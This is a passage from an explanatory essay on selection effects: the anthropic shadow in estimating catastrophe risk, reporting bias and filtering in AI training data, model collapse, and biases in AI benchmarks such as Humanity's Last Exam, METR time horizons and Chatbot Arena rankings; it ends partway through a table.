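The middle row shows the anthropic shadow. If the true chance of an eruption were 1/2, we would expect survivors to have seen one eruption in 11 periods, so the true chance would be 5.5 times the frequency they observed. But survivors would be very rare if the chance were 1/2. Counting both facts gives 72 to 1, the same ratio survivors would get if they ignored the danger and treated the eruptions as ordinary coin tosses. The danger doesn't affect the ratio because, given that there was one eruption, the chance of surviving it was 10% under either hypothesis.

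Crisford makes the same point with a planet where each catastrophe might permanently turn the sky from blue to green. People under a blue sky will, on average, find too few catastrophes in their records. But a blue sky is also evidence that catastrophes are rare, so they can ignore the sky's colour when they estimate the risk.

A defender of the shadow could object that the analogy leaves out what matters, because nobody dies when the sky changes colour. Thomas answers by imagining a Martian who has watched Earth in safety. She could have seen life on Earth end, and nobody doubts that she may take the record at face value. A human with the same record knows everything relevant that she knows. They differ only in that one can say "I am the human" and the other "I am the Martian", and neither statement seems to bear on how often volcanoes erupt.

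How people enter the data still matters. A researcher who seeks out ten people aged 100 on a Mediterranean diet learns almost nothing from the fact that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. If the researcher had picked the ten at random in their youth and all had reached 100, their survival would be good evidence for the diet. Thomas thinks that people who ignore the evidence from survival treat humanity like the first group without showing the resemblance.

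*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, uses humanity's survival for about 200,000 years as evidence about extinction risk. That survival favours an annual risk of 1 in 100 million over one of 7 in 100,000 by about a million to one. The paper also considers the possibility that a species needs a long time to develop before it can study its own past. In the extreme case, this takes the full 200,000 years, so anyone able to ask about the risk must find at least that much history. If we take this for granted, humanity's survival so far gives no evidence about the risk. Thomas replies that humanity might have died out before reaching that stage, so its survival is evidence, and the ratio is a million to one again. The same reasoning, applied to the cosmic disasters, raises Tegmark and Bostrom's minimum from 2.5 billion years to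 4.5 billion.

### Which observers count?

One defense of the anthropic shadow treats the existence of observers as given. A commenter on Crisford's post made a version of this argument, reasoning that nobody sees the histories in which they died, but later withdrew it. The argument would also imply that someone who survives Russian roulette has learned nothing about the gun.

A better defence of the anthropic shadow starts from the reasoning about life on other planets. If there are very many planets, some will have survivors whatever the risk, so it is no surprise that survivors exist. Whether this defence works depends on how people should reason about which observer they are.

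Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from some group of observers, called the reference class. Under the self-indication assumption, they should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* (2023) applies both assumptions to the Cold War. Suppose the war had either a 99% or a 10% chance of causing human extinction, and the two were equally probable beforehand. If there is only one inhabited world, both assumptions imply that people alive afterwards should favour the lower risk by 90 to 1, because the chance of survival was 90% under the lower risk and 1% under the higher.

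The answer can change if there are a vast number of worlds, each with its own cold war and the same level of risk. Suppose that on the worlds that survive, as many people live after the war as lived before it.

| Assumption | Support for the lower risk among people alive afterwards |
|---|---|
| Self-indication | 90 to 1 |
| Self-sampling from everyone who ever lives | 48 to 1 |
| Self-sampling only from people who live after a cold war | 1 to 1 |

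Only the last assumption produces the full anthropic shadow. The middle ratio is below 90 because lower risk means more people live after the war, so each of them is a smaller share of everyone who ever lives. Crisford objects that the narrow reference class is arbitrary and unclear how to define for real planets with different histories. Bostrom himself holds that a scientifically respectable conclusion should not depend heavily on the choice of reference class, as the full shadow does.

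The self-indication assumption avoids the shadow, but in the example of a billion planets it favours by 100,000 to 1 the hypothesis that life arises easily, because there would be 100,000 times as many inhabited planets. It also favours a universe with more observers over one with fewer before any astronomical evidence is collected, which Bostrom considers a good reason to reject it.

Thomas tries not to depend on either assumption. Thomas argues that people who know the chance of an event should normally be exactly that confident that it will happen, even if the event affects how many observers there will be. Thomas expects this to be controversial, because someone who matched their confidence to the known chances before knowing which person they were might have to stop matching them after finding out.

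Turchin (2022) still defends the anthropic shadow. *A Pin and a Balloon* estimates that in most plausible cases it shortens how long Earth will stay habitable by a factor of 10 to 100, which would still leave at least millions of years. Turchin worries more about "anthropic fragility", the possibility that a catastrophe is long overdue and that a small human action, such as causing modest warming, could set it off. If Thomas is right, our survival is not evidence that a catastrophe is overdue, so any evidence would have to come from the climate or the volcano itself.

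## How does selection shape the data that AI models learn from?

People never write down most of what they see, and much of what they do write never reaches an AI model. Language models learn by predicting the next word in huge collections of writing, mostly from the web. A fact enters such a collection only if someone thinks it worth writing down and the page it appears on is online when a crawler (a program that downloads web pages) visits. The site's owner must also allow the visit, a quality filter must keep the page, and removing duplicates must leave at least one copy.

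### From the world to the page

*Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) compared the number of crashes in the United States in 2006 with the number of mentions of crashes in about a trillion words of web text from around that year.

| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions in text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
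| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,300 |

Planes had about 0.002% of the crashes and 23% of the mentions. The mentions include crashes from other years and countries, so the last column is not a true rate of reporting. But planes lead cars by about 18,000 to 1, and any correction seems unlikely to close that gap.

Gordon and Van Durme use the term "reporting bias" for the mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them. In one body of text, "murdered" appears almost four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" 15 times as often as "was on time". Writers leave out what readers already know and prefer what is interesting, so they rarely mention that a man has two legs. Cyc, a database of common knowledge, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because it contained only famous people from that period.

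Text can still reveal ordinary facts indirectly. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" suggests that dropped glasses usually break. A program that only counts phrases will miss these clues, but one that learns from the whole sentence might pick them up.

### Crawlers, quality filters and duplicates

A web page only has to be online at the moment a crawler copies it. Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use, has collected pages since 2008 and keeps them after the originals disappear. Datasets that store links instead of copies, such as LAION's billions of captioned image links, shrink over time. When Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026, *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*) reused a counting test that drew on LAION, several of the images were no longer available.

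Site owners can refuse a crawler through a robots.txt file, which lists what each crawler may copy. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) checked the million most visited websites and found that 10.6% blocked GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, and 9.5% blocked Common Crawl's crawler. Among the top thousand sites, 25% blocked GPTBot.

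Refusals also depend on what a site publishes. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's study, which used news outlet ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, 55.4% of outlets with high factual accuracy refused GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those with low accuracy. Suppose a collection starts with equal numbers of pages from the two groups and loses pages from each at those rates. It keeps 44.6% of the accurate outlets' pages and 96.3% of the others', so the accurate outlets' share falls from 50% to 32%. The covariance identity gives the same drop of 18 percentage points (−0.129 / 0.705 ≈ −0.18).

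FineWeb, a cleaned English dataset drawn from Common Crawl, has changed in the same direction. Between its 2020 and 2025 releases, the share of text from highly accurate outlets fell from 0.46% to 0.26%, while the share from hyperpartisan sites grew. Much else about the web changed in those years, so the comparison doesn't show that refusals caused the fall. The comparison also excludes data that companies hold privately. For example, the *Wall Street Journal* and *Le Monde* have allowed OpenAI's crawlers under licensing agreements while blocking other companies' crawlers.

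A crawler can also ignore robots.txt. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite research from 2025 that found that crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed it. But *terms.txt* (2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare documented Perplexity, an AI search company, using undeclared crawlers to fetch pages from sites that had refused its declared crawler.

The loss is different when measured in tokens, the words and pieces of words that models read. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) found that respecting the refusals in force in January 2025 would remove 8% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb. *Apertus* (2025), which describes an open language model, reports a similar loss, from 4.9 trillion to 4.5 trillion tokens, after its developers applied recent refusals to old crawls. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti put the share at over 20% for text collected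 before 2024, but they sampled only from popular sites, which refuse more often.

Text from a site that opts out of crawling can still enter the training data through copies on other sites. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* found a *New York Times* passage that remained in the filtered dataset because another site had quoted it. The filter excluded text by website, so it missed the copy.

Quality filters come next. *FLUX* (2026) reports that language identification removed 81% of 425 billion tokens from a 2025 crawl. A widely used set of rules, such as a minimum length and a normal proportion of common words, removed another 1.4% of the original total, or about 7% of what remained. Most of the documents that failed these rules were too short, but they held only 8% of the removed tokens. About 6,000 documents that were too long held 31%.

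Filters for educational value are much stricter. To build FineWeb-Edu, the company Hugging Face had a language model score half a million snippets, then trained a classifier to score the rest the same way. Since 2022, about 9.7% of FineWeb's tokens have scored high enough to pass, up from 8.3% before. By this measure, refusals have not lowered the educational quality of the data. Combining this filter with the two from *FLUX* would leave about 1.7% of the crawl.

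Removing duplicates changes how often a fact appears in the data. If 500 sites reprint a news agency's report, strict removal leaves one copy, the same as for a post on a single blog. Gordon and Van Durme thought that counting only distinct texts might make frequency a better guide to which claims are sound. But removing duplicates cannot eliminate reporting bias, because one plane crash can lead to many different articles.

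### Does reporting bias carry over to models?

Early language models reproduced reporting bias and sometimes made it worse. *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020) compared the real frequencies of human actions with scores from three models, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. The scores from all three were further from the real frequencies than simple word counts were, mainly because the models overestimated very rare actions. BERT overestimated how often people die, perhaps because it learned from Wikipedia, which has many articles about dead people. RoBERTa learned from the web and overestimated the frequency of newsworthy events such as murder and arrest.

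Larger models overcame part of the problem. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked models for the usual colour of 198 objects that typically have only one, such as carrots. Books mention green bananas more often than yellow ones, and picking the colour that most often precedes each object's name in books gave the right answer only 44% of the time. RoBERTa scored 43%. Given five examples, the largest versions of GPT-3 and PaLM scored 82% and 81%, while the smallest GPT-3 scored 20%. Liu and colleagues accept that the large models may have learned the usual colours from longer passages, which their phrase counts would miss.

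Unusual events are harder for models to judge. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) argued that models correctly give impossible events a low probability because these rarely appear in text, but that reporting bias blurs the difference between likely and unlikely events. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) found that models also fail to distinguish possible events from impossible ones when the possible event is unusual and word relatedness gives no clue.

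Image captions leave out even more. Someone who posts a photograph from a match is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to count the people in it. Kamath and colleagues estimated that only 0.1% of captions in the LAION dataset describe where one thing is in relation to another and 0.1% mention something that is absent, while the word "black" alone appears in 3.2%.

They then tested 32 versions of OpenCLIP, a family of models trained on LAION. More data and larger models improved counting slowly and negation very slightly, but did not improve spatial or temporal reasoning. The two largest models scored 26% and 28% on a spatial test where guessing would score 25%.

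These results show that adding more captions of the same kind doesn't supply the information that captions leave out. They don't show that every large model has the same weakness, since OpenAI's o1, from 2024, scored 98% on the spatial test and 97% on the temporal one, though only 65% on negation. OpenAI has not published its training data, so the improvement could have come from better data, a better method or a larger model.

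Kamath and colleagues found that people supplied the missing facts far more often when asked for them. They had people caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. Under the instructions used for COCO, an older dataset, which excluded descriptions of the past or future, 2% of captions contained a negation and 2% a statement about time. When the instructions asked for such facts, the figures rose to 52% and 44%. They also further trained an existing model on 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting. Its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after training on the same number of ordinary examples.

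Another way to test models is to ask them how common things are in a population. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) asked questions such as how likely a 16-year-old American is to have used marijuana, and compared the answers with national data. A score of 0 meant the answers were no better than a crude guess, and 100 meant they were statistically indistinguishable from the data. The best average for an open model was 41 on questions about one characteristic, such as age, and 33 on questions that combined several.

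OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did better than the open models on a subset of the harder questions. But a rule that gave every group the overall average scored 46, and Plečko and colleagues say no model would score much above zero if they used that rule as the baseline. Letting GPT-4.1 search the web did not help on 11 tasks where it had scored zero. Reporting bias may explain some of these errors, but the study did not test for it.

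Some newer models still have a related bias. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found that Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, favoured popular answers to multiple-choice questions. In one family of models, a 64-fold increase in size improved accuracy without reducing the bias. Models that reason before they answer showed less bias.

### Companies that disappeared

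Text may also under-represent things that did not last. Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, argue that survivorship bias, familiar from closed funds, also affects language models. Journalists write mostly about active companies, so a model may learn what surviving companies are like rather than what companies in general are like. The paper cites studies in which models favoured large companies when the evidence conflicted, and were more confident about larger ones.

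Survivorship bias would explain those studies' results, but reporting bias would explain them equally well, because large companies get more coverage whether or not they last. There is probably far more text about Enron and Lehman Brothers, which both failed, than about most companies that survived. The greater danger is that models learn little about companies that left the stock market without much coverage.

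Researchers add another filter when they write test questions with hindsight. If they choose companies by amount of news coverage, they will rarely ask about those that failed. Suppose 20 of 100 companies leave the market within five years, and a model predicts that all 100 will survive. It is right about 80% of the full list and 100% of the survivors, although it cannot recognise a company in trouble. Kong and colleagues recommend drawing questions from a list of every company that existed at the time, including those that later disappeared.

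In a review of 164 conference papers on language models in finance from 2023 to 2025, only 1.2% of the papers mentioned survivorship bias, while 26.8% mentioned look-ahead bias, the use of information from after the date of a decision. These figures don't measure how much survivorship bias inflates the papers' results.

### Training on a model's own answers

Developers also train models on text that models wrote. One method is to have a model attempt each problem many times, keep the attempts that reach the right answer, and train the model on those. This filter checks only the answer, so it also keeps attempts that succeeded by luck or through mistakes that cancelled out.

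The share of bad reasoning depends on how hard the problem is. Suppose sound reasoning always reaches the right answer, and faulty reasoning does so 20% of the time, as a random guess among five options would.

| Problem | Sound attempts | Faulty attempts | Faulty attempts kept | Faulty share of kept attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 200 | 40 | 5% |
| Hard | 50 | 950 | 190 | 79% |

The filter lowers the faulty share in both cases, from 20% for the easy problem and 95% for the hard one. But most of the examples it keeps for the hard problem still contain faulty reasoning. This matters less when answers are difficult to guess. If faulty reasoning reached the right answer only 1% of the time, the faulty share among the kept examples for the hard problem would be 16%.

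The filter also changes the mix of problems. In this example, it keeps 840 solutions to the easy problem and 240 to the hard one, although the model attempted each 1,000 times. A problem that the model never solves drops out of the data. Developers can make the mix more even by limiting how many solutions they keep for each problem, but this does not add solutions to problems the model never solved.

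### Model collapse

If each generation of models trains on the output of the one before, variety can gradually disappear, which researchers call model collapse. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) study how selection affects this process. They start with a simple case in which the "model" is a bell curve. Each generation draws n samples from the current curve and fits a new curve to them.

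If the new samples replace the old data every time, the variance eventually shrinks to zero. If they are added to all the earlier data, including the original real data, the expected variance settles at a fraction

sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

of its starting value. With 100 samples in each generation, that is 98%, so keeping the old data almost completely prevents the loss.

Selection can undo this protection. Qiao and colleagues imagine a hospital that cannot see other hospitals' records and keeps only the synthetic data that most resemble its own. They prove that if selection keeps favouring samples near a single target, the variance falls to zero even when all the old data remain.

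Suppose the filter keeps the half of each batch closest to the middle of the curve. The samples it keeps have only 14% of the batch's variance. After one round, the pool is half real data and half selected samples, with 57% of the original variance. After ten rounds, the pool has about 14% of the original variance. The real data are still in the pool but make up only one-eleventh of it, and each new batch comes from a narrower curve than the last.

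Qiao and colleagues also ran ten rounds of training with image generators, keeping a quarter of the generated images in each round. Most of the selection methods compared the images with a local reference set that contained an uneven mix of real images. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 (small pictures of animals and vehicles) and CelebA (faces). FID measures how far the generated images are from real ones (lower is better), and recall measures how much of the real images' variety they cover (higher is better).

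| Selection method | FID, CIFAR-10 | Recall, CIFAR-10 | FID, faces | Recall, faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 106 | 0.48 | 96 | 0.28 |
| Nearest to cluster centres | 102 | 0.40 | 87 | 0.48 |
| Nearest to the local average | 116 | 0.35 | 87 | 0.46 |
| Matching the local covariance | 115 | 0.47 | 92 | 0.51 |
| One shared reference | 85 | 0.57 | 75 | 0.62 |
| A separate stand-in for each party | 71 | 0.58 | 69 | 0.71 |

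On CIFAR-10, the first three selection methods all reduced variety compared with random choice. On faces, all three increased variety and improved FID. Qiao and colleagues suggest that faces are so alike that even a biased reference preserves their basic features. Selection also reduced collapse when the local references contained an even mix of images. A narrow reference can therefore do harm, but it does not always. The experiments were also a severe test, because the pool excluded the real training images.

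The last two rows of the table show the proposed remedy, in which ten parties pool information about their data without exchanging the raw data. In the shared-reference version, each party repeatedly moves an artificial dataset towards its own data, and a server averages the results. In the other version, each party helps to build an artificial stand-in for its own data, and each image is scored on how well it matches that stand-in. The selection then gives less and less credit for images that suit a party whose data it already covers well. Both versions beat every local method in the table on FID and recall. Neither formally guarantees privacy without further measures, and a biased majority of parties could bias the selection for everyone.

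Other researchers have found that selection prevents collapse. Qiao and colleagues cite Feng and colleagues (2025), who kept the generated text that best matched reference data, and Fu and colleagues (2025), who proved that a model can avoid collapse by verifying its own output. The results are compatible if the verifier in the successful cases can preserve variety by rejecting errors while keeping rare but valid output. By contrast, a hospital that has never seen a rare condition may discard a valid synthetic scan of it.

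### Defect or deliberate curation?

Developers want some of these selection effects. FineWeb-Edu leaves out more than 90% of FineWeb, yet Hugging Face reported in 2024 that models trained on it beat those trained on any other open web dataset on several tests of knowledge and reasoning. Its target population is educational text, so the omission is a defect only for other uses, such as modeling how people write to their friends.

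Whether selection is a defect therefore depends on whether it brings the data closer to what the model is for. Matching the frequencies in ordinary text is often the wrong aim. Kamath and colleagues used far more counting examples than people naturally write because they wanted a model that could count. A developer who wants a model to estimate how often planes crash needs data that reflects real-world frequencies, which ordinary text does not.

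By the covariance identity, even a filter that achieves its purpose shifts the average of every trait correlated with inclusion, including traits the developer did not have in mind. Suppose 10% of good educational pages are in a regional dialect, and a classifier passes 10% of the standard pages but only 5% of the dialect ones. The dialect's share falls from 10% to about 5%, even though its pages were just as good. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite evidence that filters against "undesirable" content have disproportionately removed text from and about minorities.

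Developers may also accept a less representative dataset for ethical or legal reasons, such as respecting site owners' refusals. They must then decide what to do about sites whose wishes they do not know. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that excluding the sites known to have refused removes about 2% of MINT-1T, a dataset that includes images, while keeping only sites that appear in an existing database of robots.txt files would remove about 96%. The Apertus developers record which datasets they accept, so others can check whether those choices suit their own purposes.

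## How does selection distort tests of AI systems?

Developers and regulators judge AI models by their test scores, and selection can distort those scores at several stages. Test makers choose the questions, often picking ones that existing models get wrong. They also choose which human results to compare the models with, and developers decide which scores to publish. Some of these choices make models look worse than they are, and others make them look better.

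### Questions that models got wrong

A test stops being useful once every leading model scores close to full marks. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects, reached that point when leading models passed 90%. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI created *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) to last longer. They asked experts for questions and kept only those that leading models failed.

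*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version in *Nature*, reports that contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to find questions that the models would get wrong. About 13,000 questions met the standard, reviewers narrowed these to about 6,000 candidates, and 2,500 became the public test. A question with a short written answer qualified only if every model the organisers tried got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still qualify if one model got it right, because that model might have guessed.

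A model can fail a question because it is hard or because the answer key (the official answer) is wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate questions have a wrong key. The models solve 80% of the sound questions, and they never give the wrong answer that a bad key requires. The filter then removes 760 sound questions and no bad ones. Of the 240 that remain, 50 have a wrong key, so the share of bad keys has risen from 5% to 21%. (The covariance identity gives the same rise, 0.038 / 0.24, or 16 percentage points.)

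The problem gets worse as the models get better.

| Sound questions the models solve | Sound questions kept | Bad questions kept | Share of bad keys in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 80% | 190 | 50 | 21% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 98% | 19 | 50 | 72% |

Human reviewers could have removed the bad keys, but the organisers did not expect them to verify every answer. According to Phan and colleagues, reviewers did not have to check a contributor's full explanation if that would take more than five minutes. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Contributors could rework a question until the models failed it, which will have made some questions harder but may have made others ambiguous without the contributors noticing.

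The filter also puts the models used for filtering at a disadvantage. Suppose models A and B each know the answers to 500 of 1,000 questions, and 400 of those are the same. A test made from the 500 questions that A fails will give A a score of 0% and B a score of 20%, although the two know equally much. In practice, models do not always repeat their answers, so the filtering models scored slightly above zero on the finished test. GPT-4o got 2.7% and o1, the best of them, got 8%. The test's makers acknowledge that the low scores are partly by design and warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

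Filtering can make models look overconfident too. The test has each model give a confidence level with its answer, and most models in the *Nature* paper had calibration errors above 70%. The makers conclude that models fail to recognise when a question is beyond them. But a perfectly calibrated model that answers 1,000 questions with 80% confidence in each answer will get about 200 wrong. On a test made from only those 200, it will give the same answers with the same confidence, and all of them will be wrong. As with Microsoft's advertisements, a filter that depends on the outcome can ruin the calibration of a model that has not changed. Models released later were not used to filter the questions, but they will show some of the same effect if the same questions are difficult for them.

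### What did the audits find?

In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, checked the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that about 29% had answers that were misleading or conflicted with published research. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the answer key said oganesson. Laboratories have made only five atoms of oganesson, and it is predicted to be a solid.

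The makers then ran their own review of the biology, chemistry and health questions and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25% when they counted an answer as doubtful if even one expert dissented, so much of the gap between the two audits may come from different definitions of an error. In several cases, one reviewer settled the question with an old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed.

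The makers estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the test as a whole, based on a sample of 200 questions, which implies a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. The filter could have produced a rate like that even if contributors were quite careful. If every bad answer key got past the models and reviewers caught none, bad keys in about 3% of the 70,000 attempts would have been enough to put them in 15% of the 13,000 questions that survived.

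In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Not all the revised questions had wrong answers, because some had only a faulty explanation, which does not affect scores. The team then tested models on the original and corrected versions of the text-only questions.

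| Model | Original test | Corrected test | Original version of questions with a changed problem or answer | Corrected version of those questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 48% | 19% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 47% | 20% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 43% | 14% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 36% | 8% | 47% |
| Grok 4.1 | 20% | 29% | 8% | 43% |

These results give a rough estimate of how many questions had a fault that could affect the score. GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points on the whole test and 38.04 points on the changed questions. If its score on the other questions did not change, the changed questions make up 9.95 / 38.04, or about 26%, of the test. The other models give similar figures. Some of the changes only fixed notation, so the share of questions with wrong answer keys is probably lower.

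The models also scored between 8% and 20% on the faulty versions, so the assumption that they never match a bad key is too strict. Some faults leave the right answer unchanged, and a model may make the same mistake as the person who wrote the key. But the models did far worse on the faulty versions than on the rest of the test, as one would expect from the filter. The ranking of the five models did not change. As in the Facebook vaccine survey, an error that affects all the entries about equally does little harm to a ranking.

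The audit may also have a selection effect. Zhai and colleagues had models attempt each question eight times and treated strong disagreement with the answer key as a warning sign. This check would miss a wrong key that the models happened to match, so the audit is more likely to find errors that lower scores than errors that raise them. Experts also checked the questions independently, which should reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

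Wrong keys also limit how high a score can go. If 15.4% of the keys are wrong, a model can score above 84.6% only by agreeing with some wrong answers, perhaps after seeing them in its training data, so scores near the top of the original test will be hard to interpret. If a model that never matches a wrong key scores 74%, at most 26% of the keys can be wrong, and if 15.4% are, the model has solved about 87% of the sound questions. In the *Nature* paper, the makers announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would update regularly, so that researchers could switch to it when leading models reached the limit on scores.

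### Human times that leave out the failures

AI can also be measured against people. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on software and research tasks and then gives the same tasks to models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long these people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) estimated a horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, and found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

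Kwa and colleagues criticise tests such as Humanity's Last Exam for choosing problems that current models find hard compared with people, which biases the comparison. They wrote their own shortest tasks without looking at how models did on them, but they filtered the human results when estimating how long tasks take. People succeeded in 286 of 454 attempts at the longer tasks (63%). For most tasks, METR set the length as the geometric mean of the successful times and left out the failures.

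People who fail at a task would often have needed longer than the people who finish it. Suppose ten people attempt a task. Six finish, after two hours on average, and four give up after three hours each. Counting only the successes gives an average of two hours. But suppose everyone still working has the same chance of finishing in the next hour, however long they have already worked. Then the best estimate of the average is the total time worked divided by the number of successes, which is (12 + 12) / 6, or four hours. METR's data are censored rather than truncated, because METR knows how many attempts failed.

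This bias makes the models look worse than they are. If a task really takes people four hours but is recorded as taking two, a model that completes it half the time would have a measured horizon of two hours instead of four.

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge the bias and give two reasons for accepting it. First, working out how the chance of success depends on the time spent would have required many more attempts, which would have cost more. Second, many people failed for reasons that do not apply to models. Some lacked the right expertise, and others got bored or may have been interrupted. The pay scheme also rewarded success, so anyone who was stuck could earn more by making a quick guess or moving on to another task.

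The second reason is a claim about the target population. If a task's length means the time a qualified person would take if they kept going, it is correct to leave out people who lack the expertise. But qualified people who gave up because the task was hard belong to the target population, and METR's data do not cleanly separate the two groups.

Failures also count against models but not against people. When Kwa and colleagues included people's failures and calculated their time horizon the same way as for models, it was only about an hour and a half. One might have expected about eight hours, because participants could earn money for up to eight hours on a task. Kwa and colleagues think the pay scheme made the result artificially low.

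Timing only successful attempts probably shortens the estimated lengths of the longest tasks the most, since often fewer than half of the attempts at those tasks succeeded. Newer models' scores depend most on these tasks, so Kwa and colleagues say that they may be underestimating how fast models are improving. If the bias shortened every task by the same proportion, it would hardly affect the trend. For example, halving every task's length would halve every model's horizon, and the doubling time would stay at seven months.

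One of the main authors returned to the issue in a January 2026 note for METR, and agreed that survival analysis would increase the measured lengths. It would treat a failure after three hours as evidence that the task takes longer than that. The author also described a filter on the tasks themselves. Like most people who build tests, METR mostly makes tasks that models cannot do yet but may be able to do in a year or two. METR tries to make them equally fair to people and models, but the author accepted that some selection bias is possible.

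In a second note, from March 2026, METR identifies a bias in the opposite direction. The estimated task lengths are noisy, with about 80% of individual human times falling within a factor of three of the true length. The tasks with the longest estimates therefore tend to be ones whose lengths METR has overestimated. This inflates the measured horizons of the best models, which depend most on those tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of about 12 hours. One method of removing the noise cut the best models' horizons by about 30%, although the uncertainty ranges from no reduction to 60%.

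The March analysis did not model the failed human attempts, so nobody knows which of the two biases is larger. The choice of tasks may matter more than either bias. When METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to just over seven, mainly because the model had done very well on a handful of public research tasks. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on those tasks.

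### The winner's curse

The winner's curse makes the longest tasks look longer than they are and the best model on a leaderboard look better than it is. It also affected the best of ten drugs in Dawid's paradox.

Suppose ten models have the same true score, and each measured score differs from it by a random error that follows a bell curve. The typical size of that error is called the standard error. Each score has a 93.3% chance of being less than 1.5 standard errors above the truth. The chance that all ten fall below that point is 0.933 to the tenth power, or almost exactly one half. The top score therefore has an even chance of being at least 1.5 standard errors too high. On average, it is 1.54 standard errors too high.

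| Equal models tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 2.5 |

If ten equally good models each answer half of all questions correctly on average, the highest score on a 100-question test will be about 58%, because the standard error is five percentage points. With 1,000 questions, the standard error falls to 1.6 points and the highest score to about 52%. A longer test therefore reduces the overestimate, whereas a larger survey does not correct a biased response rate. Testing more models increases the overestimate, but slowly.

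The calculation assumes that the models' errors are independent, but models usually take the same test. If the questions happen to be easy, every model benefits, and this shared luck doesn't help any of them win. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between the tasks that different models could complete. At that correlation, only about half of each model's standard error is luck of its own (the square root of 1 − 0.73 is 0.52), and the best of ten equal models exceeds the others' average by about 0.8 standard errors instead of 1.54. The winner's score also contains the shared luck, which could raise or lower it.

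Real models also differ in quality, and when the difference is large, luck rarely decides which one scores highest. If one model is 20 points better than the rest on a test with a standard error of two points, it will almost certainly win, and its score will be about right. The winner's curse is worst when the candidates are nearly equal, as versions of one model often are.

### Private entries on a public leaderboard

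Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models, shows visitors two anonymous answers to a question, asks which they prefer, and turns the votes into scores much like chess ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, examined a practice that let some developers enter several private versions of a model, see the scores and make only one public. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing its Llama 4 models.

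To show that luck alone could produce a difference in scores, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical models to the Arena. One scored 1052 and the other 1069. The error ranges overlapped, so there was nothing wrong with the Arena's statistics, and anyone who saw both scores would have called it a tie. But a developer who could publish either score would choose 1069. On the Arena's scale, a 17-point gap implies that voters would prefer the higher-scoring model about 52.4% of the time, even though these two were identical.

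The advantage grows with the number of variants. If each score has a standard error of ten points, the highest score among 27 identical variants will be about 20 points too high on average. A competitor that enters one equally good model gets no such advantage. The error range reported with the winning score does not account for this, because it is calculated as if that score had not been selected from several.

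The Arena's organisers replied that they invite every developer to submit models for testing, and that a developer who chooses to submit fewer is not being treated unfairly. They also objected that a simulation in the paper treated the variants as equally good. They compared this to complaining that the basketball player Stephen Curry has an unfairly high shooting average because he comes from the same population as other players. The best of several variants may be a better model, just as Curry is a better shooter.

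This point is fair when the variants differ, and its importance depends on how much they differ. Suppose the true scores of the 27 variants have a standard deviation of τ points, and luck adds an error with a standard deviation of ten points. The best measured score will exceed the average variant's true score by about 2 × √(τ² + 100) points, and a share τ² / (τ² + 100) of that excess will reflect real quality.

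| Spread of true scores, τ | Excess of the best measured score | Real | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
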